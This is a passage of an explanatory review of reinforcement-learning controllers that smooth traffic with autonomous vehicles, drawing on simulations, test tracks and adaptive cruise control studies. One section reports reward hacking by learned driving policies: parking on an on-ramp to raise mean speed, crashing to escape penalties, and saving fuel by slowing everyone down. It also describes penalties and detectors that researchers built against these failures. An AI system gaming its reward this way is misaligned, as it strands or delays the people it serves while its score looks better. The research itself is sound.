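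Lichtlé and colleagues tested their earlier version with and without the planner. With 4% AVs and the recording with the strongest waves, traffic used 16.6% less fuel with the planner and 14.4% less without it. (They report increases in miles per gallon, converted here and below to fuel saved per mile.) The deployed policy probably relied on the planner more because, unlike the earlier version, it couldn't measure its leader's speed and gap.

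### Results with 4% AVs

Jang and colleagues compared a lane containing 4% AVs with a lane of only IDM drivers. The table shows results for the combined controller they deployed. The ranges cover two versions of the planner, which the team later merged for the road trial.

| Scenario | Mean speed without AVs | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 12 mph (19 km/h) | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
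| Stop-and-go wave | 40 mph (65 km/h) | −17.5 to −23.0% | +1.7 to +2.7% | −2.1 to −2.3% |

The effect on the wave is close to the earlier result for the low-speed policy alone, and it is the effect the reward was designed to produce. The lower speed adds roughly two seconds per mile to each driver's trip.

The bottleneck result is odder because throughput and speed improved a lot while fuel use hardly changed, even though the reward had no term for throughput. The first car followed a recorded speed, so the AVs can't have relieved the bottleneck itself. The extra throughput must have come from how the cars behind the first car spaced themselves and moved.

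In the bottleneck, the low-speed policy alone cut fuel use by 6.7 to 8.2%. The combined controller differs from it only above 60 mph, so switching to the other policy at those speeds lost more than half of the saving. Another controller from the same project, which didn't use reinforcement learning, also did better than the deployed one in the bottleneck, where its best version saved 4.9%. In the stop-and-go wave, its best result was 14.9%, less than the learned controller saved, so learning did have an advantage in the traffic that the policy was meant for.

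These percentages come from very few recordings, and the team used the same results to choose which controllers to deploy. This favours controllers that happen to suit those recordings, so the saving on a typical congested drive is probably smaller. The deployed controller saved about 8% in another congested run based on Interstate 24 data.

Lichtlé and colleagues tested more widely, on six recordings kept out of training. With 4% AVs, their earlier version saved 4% of the fuel when traffic was nearly free-flowing and 17% when the waves were strongest. With 10% AVs, it saved 7% and 22%.

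They also tested the policy with simulated lane changes, which they had left out of training. At 4% AVs, the saving fell from 17% to 13% on the recording with the strongest waves and from 15% to 8% on another, but rose slightly on the two calmest recordings. Lane changes improved throughput because other drivers filled the gaps that the AVs had opened, so a cut-in that weakens an AV's smoothing may also make better use of the road. Even with lane changes, throughput in the strongest waves was 5% lower than with human drivers only.

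Jang and colleagues describe an earlier project that used a more realistic road, a calibrated multi-lane model of part of Interstate 210 in California. A low speed limit at the downstream end caused waves, and the policy received only the AV's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. The policy was trained with 10% AVs and a downstream limit of 5 m/s, and under those conditions it cut average fuel use by 25% without reducing throughput. The savings persisted at other penetration rates and downstream speeds, even though the policy's inputs did not include the downstream speed.

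### Policies that aim for throughput or speed

A policy can also learn to increase throughput. *Flow* rewarded the mean speed of all vehicles and penalized the AV's acceleration. The number of cars on a ring road is fixed, so throughput rises with mean speed.

In its main experiment, one AV shared a single-lane ring with 21 IDM drivers. The AV's inputs were its own speed, the gap ahead and the difference in speed from its leader. It removed the waves and brought traffic close to the highest steady speed that human drivers could have held without waves, which was 4.82 m/s on a 260-metre ring. A hand-written controller reached 4.15 m/s. The learned policy had trained on rings of 220 to 270 metres and also worked on slightly shorter and longer ones.

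The same framework produced very uneven gains on other roads. One AV among 14 cars raised mean speed by 57% on a figure-eight with an unsignalled crossing, while six AVs among 44 cars raised it by 6% on a two-lane ring. The 6% gain, unlike the 57%, is measured against the speed of human traffic without waves, so the gain over ordinary traffic would be larger.

When 11 of the 22 cars on the single-lane ring were AVs, the gain was 27%. The AVs drove in a row and followed one another more closely than IDM drivers do. Some of the gain at high penetration rates therefore comes from replacing human drivers with AVs, and would appear even if the AVs did not affect the remaining drivers.

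Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) simulated **a bottleneck that responds to the AVs** in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*. Their model is a small version of the approach to the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, in which four lanes merge into two and then one. Traffic flows freely up to about 2,300 vehicles per hour. Above about 2,500, a jam almost always forms, the outflow drops to about 1,550, and the jam persists until the inflow stays low for a long time. Traffic engineers call this loss of outflow a capacity drop.

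The reward was the number of vehicles that got through. The AVs learned to stop before the first merge and enter it at intervals, like the traffic lights that hold cars on a motorway slip road. Each stopped AV also held back the people queuing behind it.

| AVs | Vehicles per hour through the bottleneck | Change from about 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,817 | +17% |
| 10% | 1,888 | +22% |
| 20% | 1,980 | +28% |
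| 40% | 2,034 | +31% |

At a 40% penetration rate, the AVs did as well as traffic lights in the same simulation. The results come from the best of 35 training attempts at each penetration rate, and the AVs had information about how many vehicles were in the bottleneck.

This strategy works only if the people behind a stopped AV stay there. The simulated drivers followed the Krauss model, in which a driver goes as fast as possible while keeping enough distance to stop if the leader brakes hard. They didn't get impatient, and they couldn't change lanes. When Vinitsky and colleagues allowed lane changes without retraining the controller, drivers moved into whichever lane was flowing, and much of the gain disappeared when AVs were a small share of traffic. The simulator may exaggerate the problem because it lets cars change lanes instantly. The team suggests banning lane changes there with painted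 lines.

The policies were also sensitive to the share of AVs in traffic. At 10%, an average of nine human drivers follow each AV into the bottleneck, so the next AV has to wait for them to clear. At 40%, only one or two follow. A policy trained at 10% kept waiting too long when there were more AVs. Training at random penetration rates from 5% to 40% largely fixed this, and the best such policy let through about 1,850 vehicles per hour at every rate tested.

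Later work on open roads reports similar gains. *A Multi-Agent Rollout Approach for Highway Bottleneck Decongestion in Mixed Autonomy* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 9.4% cut in average travel time through bottlenecks in a simulation of a real road network with 10% AVs. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Speed Controllers in Mixed Autonomy Condition* (Wang, Zinat Matin and Delle Monache, 2024) adds a single AV to a model that treats traffic as a fluid. Average speed rose by 17%, while the AV went 27% slower. The policy had access to the traffic density along the whole road, which no real car has, and the fluid model has no individual drivers who could overtake or tailgate.

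**Intersections** need many more AVs. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (Yan and Wu, 2021) achieved nearly the best possible throughput with 33 to 50% AVs, which learned to take turns much as they would at traffic lights. But no vehicle in the simulation turned left or right.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning*, used a much wider range of real layouts. Their benchmark has 444 scenarios built from 111 intersections and roundabouts in 20 countries, with IDM drivers and no traffic lights. They trained one policy on 372 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 72. They rewarded it for throughput, short waits and avoiding collisions. Unlike the Interstate 24 controller, it receives the positions and speeds of vehicles up to 20 metres behind.

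The headline result, 64% more throughput than with traffic lights, is for traffic made up entirely of AVs. At 40% AVs, throughput was less than a third of what traffic lights achieved, and the policy began to outperform them only at 90%. One likely reason is that an AV can hold back a lane only if it is at the front, and large intersections have many lanes.

Xiao and colleagues also report that average waiting time was 74% lower with 100% AVs than with traffic lights. Their traffic-light figure for the whole test set, 503 seconds, can't be an average of their separate figures for intersections (468 seconds) and roundabouts (205 seconds), because it is higher than both. Taken separately, waiting time fell by 61% at intersections and 96% at roundabouts with 100% AVs. With 40% AVs, it was slightly longer than with traffic lights at intersections and about 50% longer at roundabouts. The AVs could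 also accelerate at up to 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage.

### What changed between training and testing

A policy may score well in the simulator it trained in only because it has adapted to that simulator, so most of these teams changed something before testing.

| Policy | Training | Changes in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtlé and colleagues, earlier Interstate 24 policy | four recordings, one AV per 25 cars, no lane changes | six other recordings, 10% AVs, lane changes, no planner |
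| Jang and colleagues, Interstate 210 policy | 10% AVs, downstream speed of 5 m/s | other penetration rates and downstream speeds |
| *Flow*, single-lane ring | 220 to 270 metres | 210 to 290 metres, random noise in drivers' acceleration |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | inflow of 2,400 vehicles per hour, no lane changes | other inflows and penetration rates, lane changes |
| Xiao and colleagues | 372 scenarios | 72 other scenarios |

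These checks make it unlikely that the Interstate 24 policies only memorised a few waves, and they exposed weaknesses in the bottleneck policy. But in every row, the simulated drivers follow the same car-following formula in testing as in training. *Flow* went furthest by adding noise absent from training, and its policy still removed the waves. The paper nonetheless lists the effect of errors in the simulation model as an open question.

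The gains appear in quite different models of traffic, including those with IDM drivers, those with Krauss drivers and those that treat traffic as a fluid, so they probably don't depend on a peculiarity of the IDM. This support is weaker than it seems, because each team trained a new policy for its own model. Training a policy with one kind of driver and testing it with another would be more informative.

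The spacing of the AVs can also matter. The Interstate 24 evaluations put exactly 24 human drivers behind each AV. If 4% of cars were AVs in random positions, about one AV in seven would have at least 49 human drivers behind it before the next AV. At 10 m/s, 49 of the simulated drivers would amplify a 40-second fluctuation by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.26 for 24. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) describes a similar problem in city networks, where an uneven distribution of AVs can leave some intersections with no coordination.

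A more serious uncertainty is how strongly real people amplify waves. The simulated drivers amplify a fluctuation by about 1% per car. If real drivers amplified it by 3%, 24 of them would double it, and an AV with a gain of 0.79 would only reduce that to 1.6 times the original size. But larger waves also waste more fuel, so there would be more to save. The fuel saving on a real road could therefore be larger or smaller than in the simulator.

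## Simulation: when a better average harms particular drivers

The gains described so far are averages over all the cars in a simulation. An average can improve while a few drivers end up far worse off, and training may well produce a controller that has this effect if the reward allows it.

### The blocked ramp

The clearest case is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They simulated a highway with an on-ramp, where a learned policy controlled some of the cars and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the rest. They wanted short journeys and gentle acceleration, but one version of their reward used the mean speed of all the cars in place of journey time. Cars controlled by small neural networks merged and slightly slowed the highway traffic. Cars controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there, which raised the mean speed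 because drivers on the highway no longer had to brake for merging cars.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reproduced this behaviour and pointed out that the stopped AV also blocks every car behind it on the ramp. Those drivers wait until the simulation ends.

Mean speed can hide harm to particular drivers. Suppose 27 cars are on the highway and 3 are on the ramp, with an AV at the front of the ramp, and every car has 1.2 km to go.

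| | AV merges | AV stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 27 cars on the highway | 20 m/s, arrive after 60 s | 24 m/s, arrive after 50 s |
| 3 cars on the ramp | 10 m/s, arrive after 120 s | 0 m/s, never arrive |
| Mean speed | 19 m/s | 21.6 m/s |
| Mean travel time | 66 s | grows without limit |

Mean speed rises by 14%. Mean travel time passes 66 seconds once the ramp has been blocked for three and a half minutes, and after ten minutes it is at least 105 seconds. The two measures give different results because a car's speed can't go below zero, so three stopped cars can lower the mean speed only by a limited amount, while their travel time can grow without limit.

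Rewarding short travel times would help, but it wouldn't rule out blocking the ramp. Suppose a new car arrives on the highway every 2 seconds and saves 10 seconds because nobody merges. The highway drivers then save a total of 5 seconds of travel time every second, while the three cars on the ramp lose a total of 3. Blocking the ramp reduces total travel time as long as fewer than five cars are waiting. A policy that minimises average travel time could therefore still strand a few people next to a busy enough highway.

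The simulator also makes this strategy easier than it would be on a real road. An IDM driver waits behind a stopped car forever, but a person would honk, squeeze past on the shoulder or call the police.

### Larger networks, worse traffic

Pan and colleagues trained policies on each of four flawed rewards for traffic and scored them on the real goal.

| Flaw in the reward | Did larger networks do worse on the real goal? | Did behaviour change abruptly? |
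|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | yes | yes |
| Mean speed in place of journey time | yes | yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |

The last flaw resembles a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues varied how capable the policies were by changing the width and depth of the networks. Across their experiments, which also covered a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game, the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the real goal. In three of the four traffic cases, the score on the real goal fell suddenly at a particular network size, when the policy switched to a different way of driving. They call this a phase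 transition. A team testing several small networks could therefore see a steady trend and get no warning of what the next size up would do.

The precision of the AV's acceleration mattered as well as network size. When acceleration was rounded to finer rather than coarser steps, with the same network, the policy scored about the same on the flawed reward but worse on the real goal.

Pan and colleagues chose these flaws to study them, so we can't infer from their results how often designers make such mistakes. But the flaws are ordinary. *Flow*, for example, rewarded mean speed, which was a reasonable choice on its ring road because nobody could be left waiting on a ramp.

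### Keeping the policy close to human driving

A designer has reason to pick mean speed as a reward, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in normal traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this observation.

They start from a base policy $\pi_0$, which in the traffic case imitates IDM drivers. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $J(\pi,R)$ the average reward that a policy $\pi$ collects, with later rewards counting less. The proxy is acceptable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur when the base policy drives. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on such a proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

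$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_0,R)$$

The correlation covers only the base policy's behavior. Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp indefinitely, so we can learn almost nothing from the correlation about whether mean speed is a good measure when someone does.

This suggests penalising the policy for ending up in situations that are rare under the base policy. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that the policy spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$ (again with later times counting less), and let $\mu_0$ be the same for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

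$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}, \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In theory it should equal $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

The ratio inside the brackets makes the penalty much larger when a rare behaviour becomes common than when a common behaviour becomes slightly more common. Suppose the base policy spends 0.1% of its time stopped on a ramp and the new policy spends 50%. If "stopped on a ramp" and "everything else" are the only two situations, the square root is about 16. If the new policy raised some common behaviour from 10% of the time to 12%, the square root would be about 0.07.

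Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for a policy that enters only situations the base policy also enters, the true reward improves if the gain in the proxy, measured in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Designers with a good estimate of $r$ can check this condition without measuring the true reward, but the result doesn't guarantee that training will find an improvement.

Nobody can compute $\mu_\pi$ exactly for a traffic simulation, so a second neural network estimates the ratio by learning to tell the two policies' situations apart. The table gives the results for the merge. The true reward mainly reflects mean journey time, and values closer to zero are better.

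| How the policy was obtained | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on mean speed, no penalty | −57.4 |
| Base policy imitating IDM drivers | −2.28 |
| Mean speed, penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Mean speed, penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, training on mean speed made traffic about 25 times worse by this measure than it was under the base policy. With the best penalty, training on the same flawed reward gave a result twice as good as the base policy's and not far from the best achievable. The simpler penalty, which only compares the actions the trained and base policies would choose, did nearly as well in this environment but not in some others.

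The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. At half the best value, the typical training run was still fine, but the spread among the five runs was so large that some must have failed. At a quarter, the typical run failed badly. At five times the best value, the true reward fell to −1.85, most of the way back to the base policy's. The team picked the best value by looking at the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy reward couldn't do.

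Wave-smoothing cars work by driving differently from people, for example by leaving large gaps and slowing down early. A penalty for unusual situations discourages these useful behaviours as well as parking on the ramp. The guarantee also applies only to the average true reward, so it would allow a policy that makes most journeys slightly better and a few much worse.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that policies trained with this method still sometimes entered situations that the base policy never reaches. They blame too little training of the second network, and more training greatly reduced the problem. Their own method trains the policy to do well on the worst of all possible true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same merge simulation, it gave better worst-case results than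 the earlier method while staying competitive on the actual true reward. One variant also shows which features of traffic, such as speed or the distance between cars, the worst-case reward depends on, so a designer can see where the proxy is weak. But the designer still has to choose a value for the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to pick the best one.

### Five rewards for the Interstate 24 controller

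The blocked ramp was a deliberate experiment, but the team behind the Interstate 24 controller ran into similar failures while trying to make it work. Jang and colleagues list five versions of the controller, with the reward for each and what went wrong. They report gains in miles per gallon for all the traffic.

| Version | What the reward counted | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AV's fuel and acceleration | crashes, very large gaps |
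| 2 | as 1, plus a fixed bonus per step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | crashes and large gaps continued; no fuel saving for traffic |
| 3 | as 2, but with the fuel of the AV and 24 followers | no crashes; 20% gain; AV kept the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | as 3, plus a small penalty for large gaps | reasonable gaps; 23% gain |
| 5 (on the road) | as 3, plus a penalty for departing from the planner's target speed | reasonable gaps; 23% gain |

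The first version penalized every step and gave no positive rewards. The simulated cars avoided further penalties by crashing, presumably because a crash ended the run. The second version added a bonus for each step, which should have made longer runs worthwhile, but the crashes continued. Most of the resulting policies increased fuel use, and the few that saved fuel did so only for the AV.

The third version counted the followers' fuel, which brought the reward much closer to the real goal. But the policy in this version also planned over a longer period, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from counting the followers' fuel.

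The third version's gaps are a milder example of the same kind of failure. The AV kept its gap at the limit where the hand-written rule forced it to accelerate. This was sensible given the reward, since a larger gap leaves more room to absorb a wave and was not penalized until it reached the limit. The fourth version penalized larger gaps.

Limits on the gap also help prevent the controller from saving fuel by stopping, which Jang and colleagues call the "degenerate energy-optimal solution". They argue that penalizing fuel use at every step still rewards good fuel economy, because the simulation covers a fixed length of road. That argument fails if a run lasts a fixed time, as in the 50-second runs used to train the earlier version, because a slow car then covers less road and receives a smaller fuel penalty.

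### Saving fuel by slowing everyone down

The later controllers still showed a less extreme version of stopping. The team tested its policies on a recording of free-flowing traffic, with AVs making up 4% of vehicles. The table shows the results for one of the two versions of the speed planner.

| | No AVs | Low-speed policy | High-speed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | 36.9 | 49.2 | 36.8 |
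| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 2,136 | 2,187 | 2,171 |
| Mean speed (mph) | 71.9 | 52.1 | 72.1 |

The low-speed policy cut fuel use by 25% and raised throughput by 2%, but it also slowed traffic by 28%, which added 19 seconds to each mile. Drivers lost about 46 minutes for every gallon saved, or 12 minutes per litre.

Throughput did not reveal the slower driving because the number of cars per mile of road rose by about 41%. Most of the fuel saving probably came from driving slowly, since free-flowing traffic has few stop-and-go waves to smooth.

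The hand-written controllers from the same project also slowed the traffic in this test, by 12 to 15%. The single-lane simulator exaggerates the delay because nobody can overtake. On a real motorway, many drivers would overtake a car doing 50 mph in 70 mph traffic, which would save them time but add lane changes.

The designers responded by switching to the high-speed policy above 60 mph, which restored the speed but eliminated the fuel saving. The combined controller's results in this test match the high-speed policy's exactly, so the AVs evidently never dropped below 60 mph. The test therefore doesn't show what happens in free-flowing traffic at 55 mph, where the low-speed policy would be active.

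### Who pays

On the blocked ramp, a few people bear all the harm, and everyone on the highway gains a little. In the free-flow test, everyone behind an AV loses time but also saves fuel. That trade-off is easier to defend, although drivers might reasonably object that they could have slowed down themselves if they had wanted to save fuel.

Many studies report only measures that can't distinguish these cases. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, evaluates its policies by average waiting time and throughput. A car that never gets through an intersection adds nothing to throughput, and its wait barely changes an average over hundreds of cars. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) cites research on transport equity that would include the distribution of burdens in the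 objective.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* tests this on a simulated network of 18 intersections in Colorado Springs. Policies trained for efficiency tend to neglect roads with little traffic, because clearing busy roads earns more reward. The paper adds a penalty for uneven queues, equal to the variance in queue length across the eight directions of approach. It measures the longest period during which the average wait on any one approach exceeded a minute, and the wait that only 1% of drivers exceeded.

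| | Traffic lights, no AVs | Earlier learned policy, 90% AVs | With queue penalty, 90% AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest neglect of one approach | 500 s | 375 s | 140 s |
| Wait exceeded by 1% of drivers | 135 s | 128 s | 61 s |

The average wait also fell, by a third compared with the earlier learned policy, so greater fairness didn't reduce efficiency in this case. The new policy also received better information about possible collisions, so the queue penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement. Unfairness isn't unique to AVs, since traffic lights did worst of all, with one approach neglected for the entire 500 seconds of measurement.

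In the same paper, however, when 40% of vehicles were AVs, sending some of them on detours to intersections with too few AVs raised intersection throughput by 9%. But the average wait rose slightly, the longest neglect rose from 243 to 281 seconds, and the wait exceeded by 1% of drivers rose from 107 to 126 seconds.

### Whether testing is enough

People who build these controllers can fairly reply that the simulations worked as intended. The Interstate 24 team found the crashes, the huge gaps and the 52 mph traffic in simulation and fixed them before putting the controller on the road. Reward design usually takes several attempts, and failures in simulation harm no one.

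This reply applies only to harms that someone thought to measure. The free-flow problem was obvious because the results reported mean speed alongside fuel and throughput. The Interstate 24 simulator had a single lane and no ramps, so it could not show an AV delaying drivers trying to merge. The real controller is unlikely to park on a ramp, since its reward includes a target speed and it ran on the motorway itself. But an AV on the motorway could still make merging easier or harder for other drivers, and these tests couldn't show which.

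An automatic check for strange behaviour might catch harms that nobody thought of. Pan and colleagues tried three simple detectors, which compare a new policy's actions with those of a small policy that people have already checked. A detector that guessed at random would rate a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 50% of the time. On the merge with the mean-speed reward, the three detectors did so 53, 55 and 71% of the time. They did better when the flaw concerned a bottleneck, at 74 to 89%, but no detector was best on every task, so a designer who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't tell which one to use.

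## Test tracks: waves made and removed under controlled conditions

In a simulation, the drivers behind an AV follow a formula. Track experiments replace them with real people on a closed road, where researchers can choose the number of cars and switch a controller on and off.

### Jams with no bottleneck

*Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of whether a jam can form without a cause such as a slip road or a tunnel. The researchers put 22 cars on a flat, single-lane circle 230 metres round. They asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h, follow the car ahead safely and otherwise try to hold their speed. Each car had about 10.5 metres of road, including its own length, which is tight for that speed.

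At first, the cars stayed evenly spaced. Small differences in the gaps then appeared and grew, and after about three minutes five cars were in a jam, some of them stopped. Drivers at the front of the jam pulled away while others arrived at the back, so the jam moved backwards around the circle at roughly 20 km/h. Cars outside it drove at about 40 km/h. A run with 23 cars produced a jam that moved at the same speed, which is close to the speed of jams on real motorways.

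Every part of the circle was the same, and nobody could join, leave or change lanes, so the jam must have come from the drivers' reactions to one another. Sugiyama and colleagues argue that small fluctuations die out below a critical density of cars and grow above it. In their view, a bottleneck on a real road matters because it pushes the density over this limit. The experiment shows that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but it does not show how many real jams form that way.

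*Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that put between 10 and 40 identical cars on a 314-metre circle in a baseball stadium to find the critical density. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more. Shen and colleagues later fitted a simple driver model to the 2008 experiment alone, and in simulation it gave a threshold of 27 cars for the larger circle.

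The team had discarded most of the first day's data. The drivers were extremely cautious that day, and their speeds didn't become more uneven as the track filled up, even with 40 cars on it. On the second day, drivers from the same group of 52 students produced waves with 28 cars. A model with a threshold of 27 cars would have fit only the second day's results.

### One controlled car among twenty

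Stern and colleagues used a 260-metre circle with 21 or 22 cars. In one car, software could control the speed while a person steered. University employees drove the others. The researchers told them to drive as if in rush hour, not to overtake or tailgate, and to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened. The instruction to catch up kept drivers from smoothing the waves on purpose, but it also means the researchers partly chose the behaviour that their controlled car had to correct.

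The controlled car drove like the others until a wave had lasted at least 45 seconds. Then one of three control methods took over. All three use the fact that a car driving steadily at a wave's average speed covers the same distance as the cars ahead without braking as they do. The methods differ in how they find that speed.

**Experiment A** used a controller called FollowerStopper. The researchers set a target speed $U$, and the car drove at $U$ whenever the gap $\Delta x$ was large enough. At shorter gaps, the controller chose a lower speed:

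$$v^{\text{cmd}}=\begin{cases}0 & \Delta x\le\Delta x_1\\[2pt] v\,\dfrac{\Delta x-\Delta x_1}{\Delta x_2-\Delta x_1} & \Delta x_1<\Delta x\le\Delta x_2\\[6pt] v+(U-v)\,\dfrac{\Delta x-\Delta x_2}{\Delta x_3-\Delta x_2} & \Delta x_2<\Delta x\le\Delta x_3\\[6pt] U & \Delta x>\Delta x_3\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the leader's speed or $U$, whichever is lower. When the car isn't closing on its leader, the three thresholds are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres. When it is closing at 3 m/s, they rise to 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres, so the car starts slowing earlier.

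**Experiment B** used no automation. An observer calculated the average speed over the previous lap, and a trained driver tried to hold that speed, first 14 mph and then 16 mph (6.3 and 7.2 m/s), slowing only for safety.

In **Experiment C**, the car set its target speed without outside help, using its own average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. It aimed up to 1 m/s faster when the gap to the car ahead was long, and matched that car's speed when the gap was very short.

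People wrote all three rules by hand. The policy that *Flow* trained for a similar ring drove only simulated cars. The track results therefore show that one car can smooth real traffic, but not that a learned policy can.

The researchers changed the target speed several times during Experiment A:

| Time (s) | Controlled car | Speed variation (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
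|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–79 | ordinary driving, before the wave | 1.87 | 18.8 | 1.66 | 1,809 |
| 79–126 | ordinary driving, wave present | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| 126–222 | target 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| 222–292 | target 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| 292–347 | target 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| 347–415 | target 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
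| 415–463 | target 7.5 m/s | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| 463–567 | ordinary driving | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

Speed variation is the standard deviation of speed across all the cars over the whole period. At 7.5 m/s, the wave was gone and hard braking had almost stopped. At 8 m/s, the car's target speed was higher than the speed of the traffic around it, so it kept closing its gap and braking, and a wave returned. An error of 0.5 m/s was therefore enough to undo much of the benefit, and on a motorway the right speed keeps changing.

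The next table compares the first period with a wave and the best period of control in each experiment.

| | A: software, target set by researchers | B: trained driver | C: software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed variation | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Hard braking | −99% | −76% | −74% |
| Fuel per km | −43% | −22% | −28% |
| Throughput | +14% | +10% | −2.5% |

Using only the best period overstates the controllers' fuel savings. In Experiment A, fuel use was 43% lower than in the original wave during the best period, but only 32% lower after the target speed went back to 7.5 m/s. These savings are also measured against traffic that already had a wave. In Experiment C, the cars used 17.7 litres per 100 km before the wave, 29.0 during it and 20.9 under control, so the controller reversed most of the increase. A second wave formed while the controller was running, and the controller damped it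 too.

Experiment B provides the best evidence that the waves do not fade by themselves. When the trained driver went back to ordinary driving, fuel use rose from 17.0 to 21.6 litres per 100 km and hard braking from 2.27 to 9.43 events. Both returned almost exactly to their levels before control began. The wave also came back in Experiment A, but throughput over the final period was the highest of the run, probably because the wave took a while to grow.

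Each method had only one run, so the ranking of the three doesn't mean much. The drop in throughput in Experiment C is still a little discouraging, since only that controller found its target speed without help. The published figures also average over all the cars, so they don't show whether the driver directly behind the controlled car did better or worse than the rest.

### Cars that anyone can buy

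Stern and colleagues designed their controllers to smooth traffic, whereas carmakers design adaptive cruise control (ACC) for the buyer. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested ACC on seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each test car used ACC to follow a lead car driving a set pattern of speeds, and the team fitted a car-following model to the data from more than 1,200 miles of driving. Based on the fitted model, all seven cars failed the standard test for string stability at both the shortest and the longest gap setting.

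The team then checked this with seven identical real cars following a lead car at 50 mph, with ACC on the shortest gap setting. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each following car slowed more than the one in front. The last one dropped below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its ACC, and the system handed control back to the driver.

The original 6 mph disturbance had therefore grown to 25 mph. The 19 mph given earlier, from the review by Korbmacher and colleagues, is the size of the increase, not of the final disturbance. The disturbance grew by about 23% per car, not the 15% estimated from the review's figure. By comparison, the simulated Interstate 24 drivers amplify a fluctuation by only about 1% per car, even at the speeds where they are least stable.

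If the growth was even along the line, the first follower slowed by about 7 mph when its leader slowed by 6. The driver of that car would hardly notice, and would think the ACC was working well because it kept its distance and braked gently. Six cars further back, another driver lost half their speed and had to take over. So a controller can satisfy its own driver, sell widely and still make traffic worse for the people behind. A controller designed around the comfort of the person inside can do this even if it isn't a learned policy with a badly chosen reward.

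The line of real cars also slowed more than the model predicted. In a simulation with the fitted model, the last car slowed to just under 34 mph, which would have left its ACC running. Testing one car at a time and simulating the rest would therefore have revealed the instability, but not that the ACC would hand control back to the driver.

Track tests of five ACC cars at AstaZero in Sweden and ten at ZalaZONE in Hungary also found string instability, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. The cars in Sweden took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond to the vehicle ahead.

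A string-unstable system doesn't amplify every disturbance, though. In their companion study, Gunter and colleagues fitted a model to one 2015 electric luxury sedan at its shortest and longest gap settings.

| | Shortest gap | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 0.5 s | 1.7 s |
| Periods that grow | over 18 s | over 53 s |
| Largest growth per car | about 15% | about 5% |
| Effect of 15 simulated cars on sudden braking | amplified | damped |

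A fitted model predicts that, even at the longest gap, a braking disturbance shrinks at first but starts to grow again in lines of more than about 30 cars. Most of the disturbance from brief braking fades from car to car, but the slow part of it grows and eventually dominates. Nobody drove lines this long, and a similar model underestimated the growth in the test with real cars.

Drivers can reduce the problem by choosing a longer gap. In the 2018 cars, disturbances generally grew more slowly at the longest setting, although the setting made almost no difference for two models.

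### Electric cars

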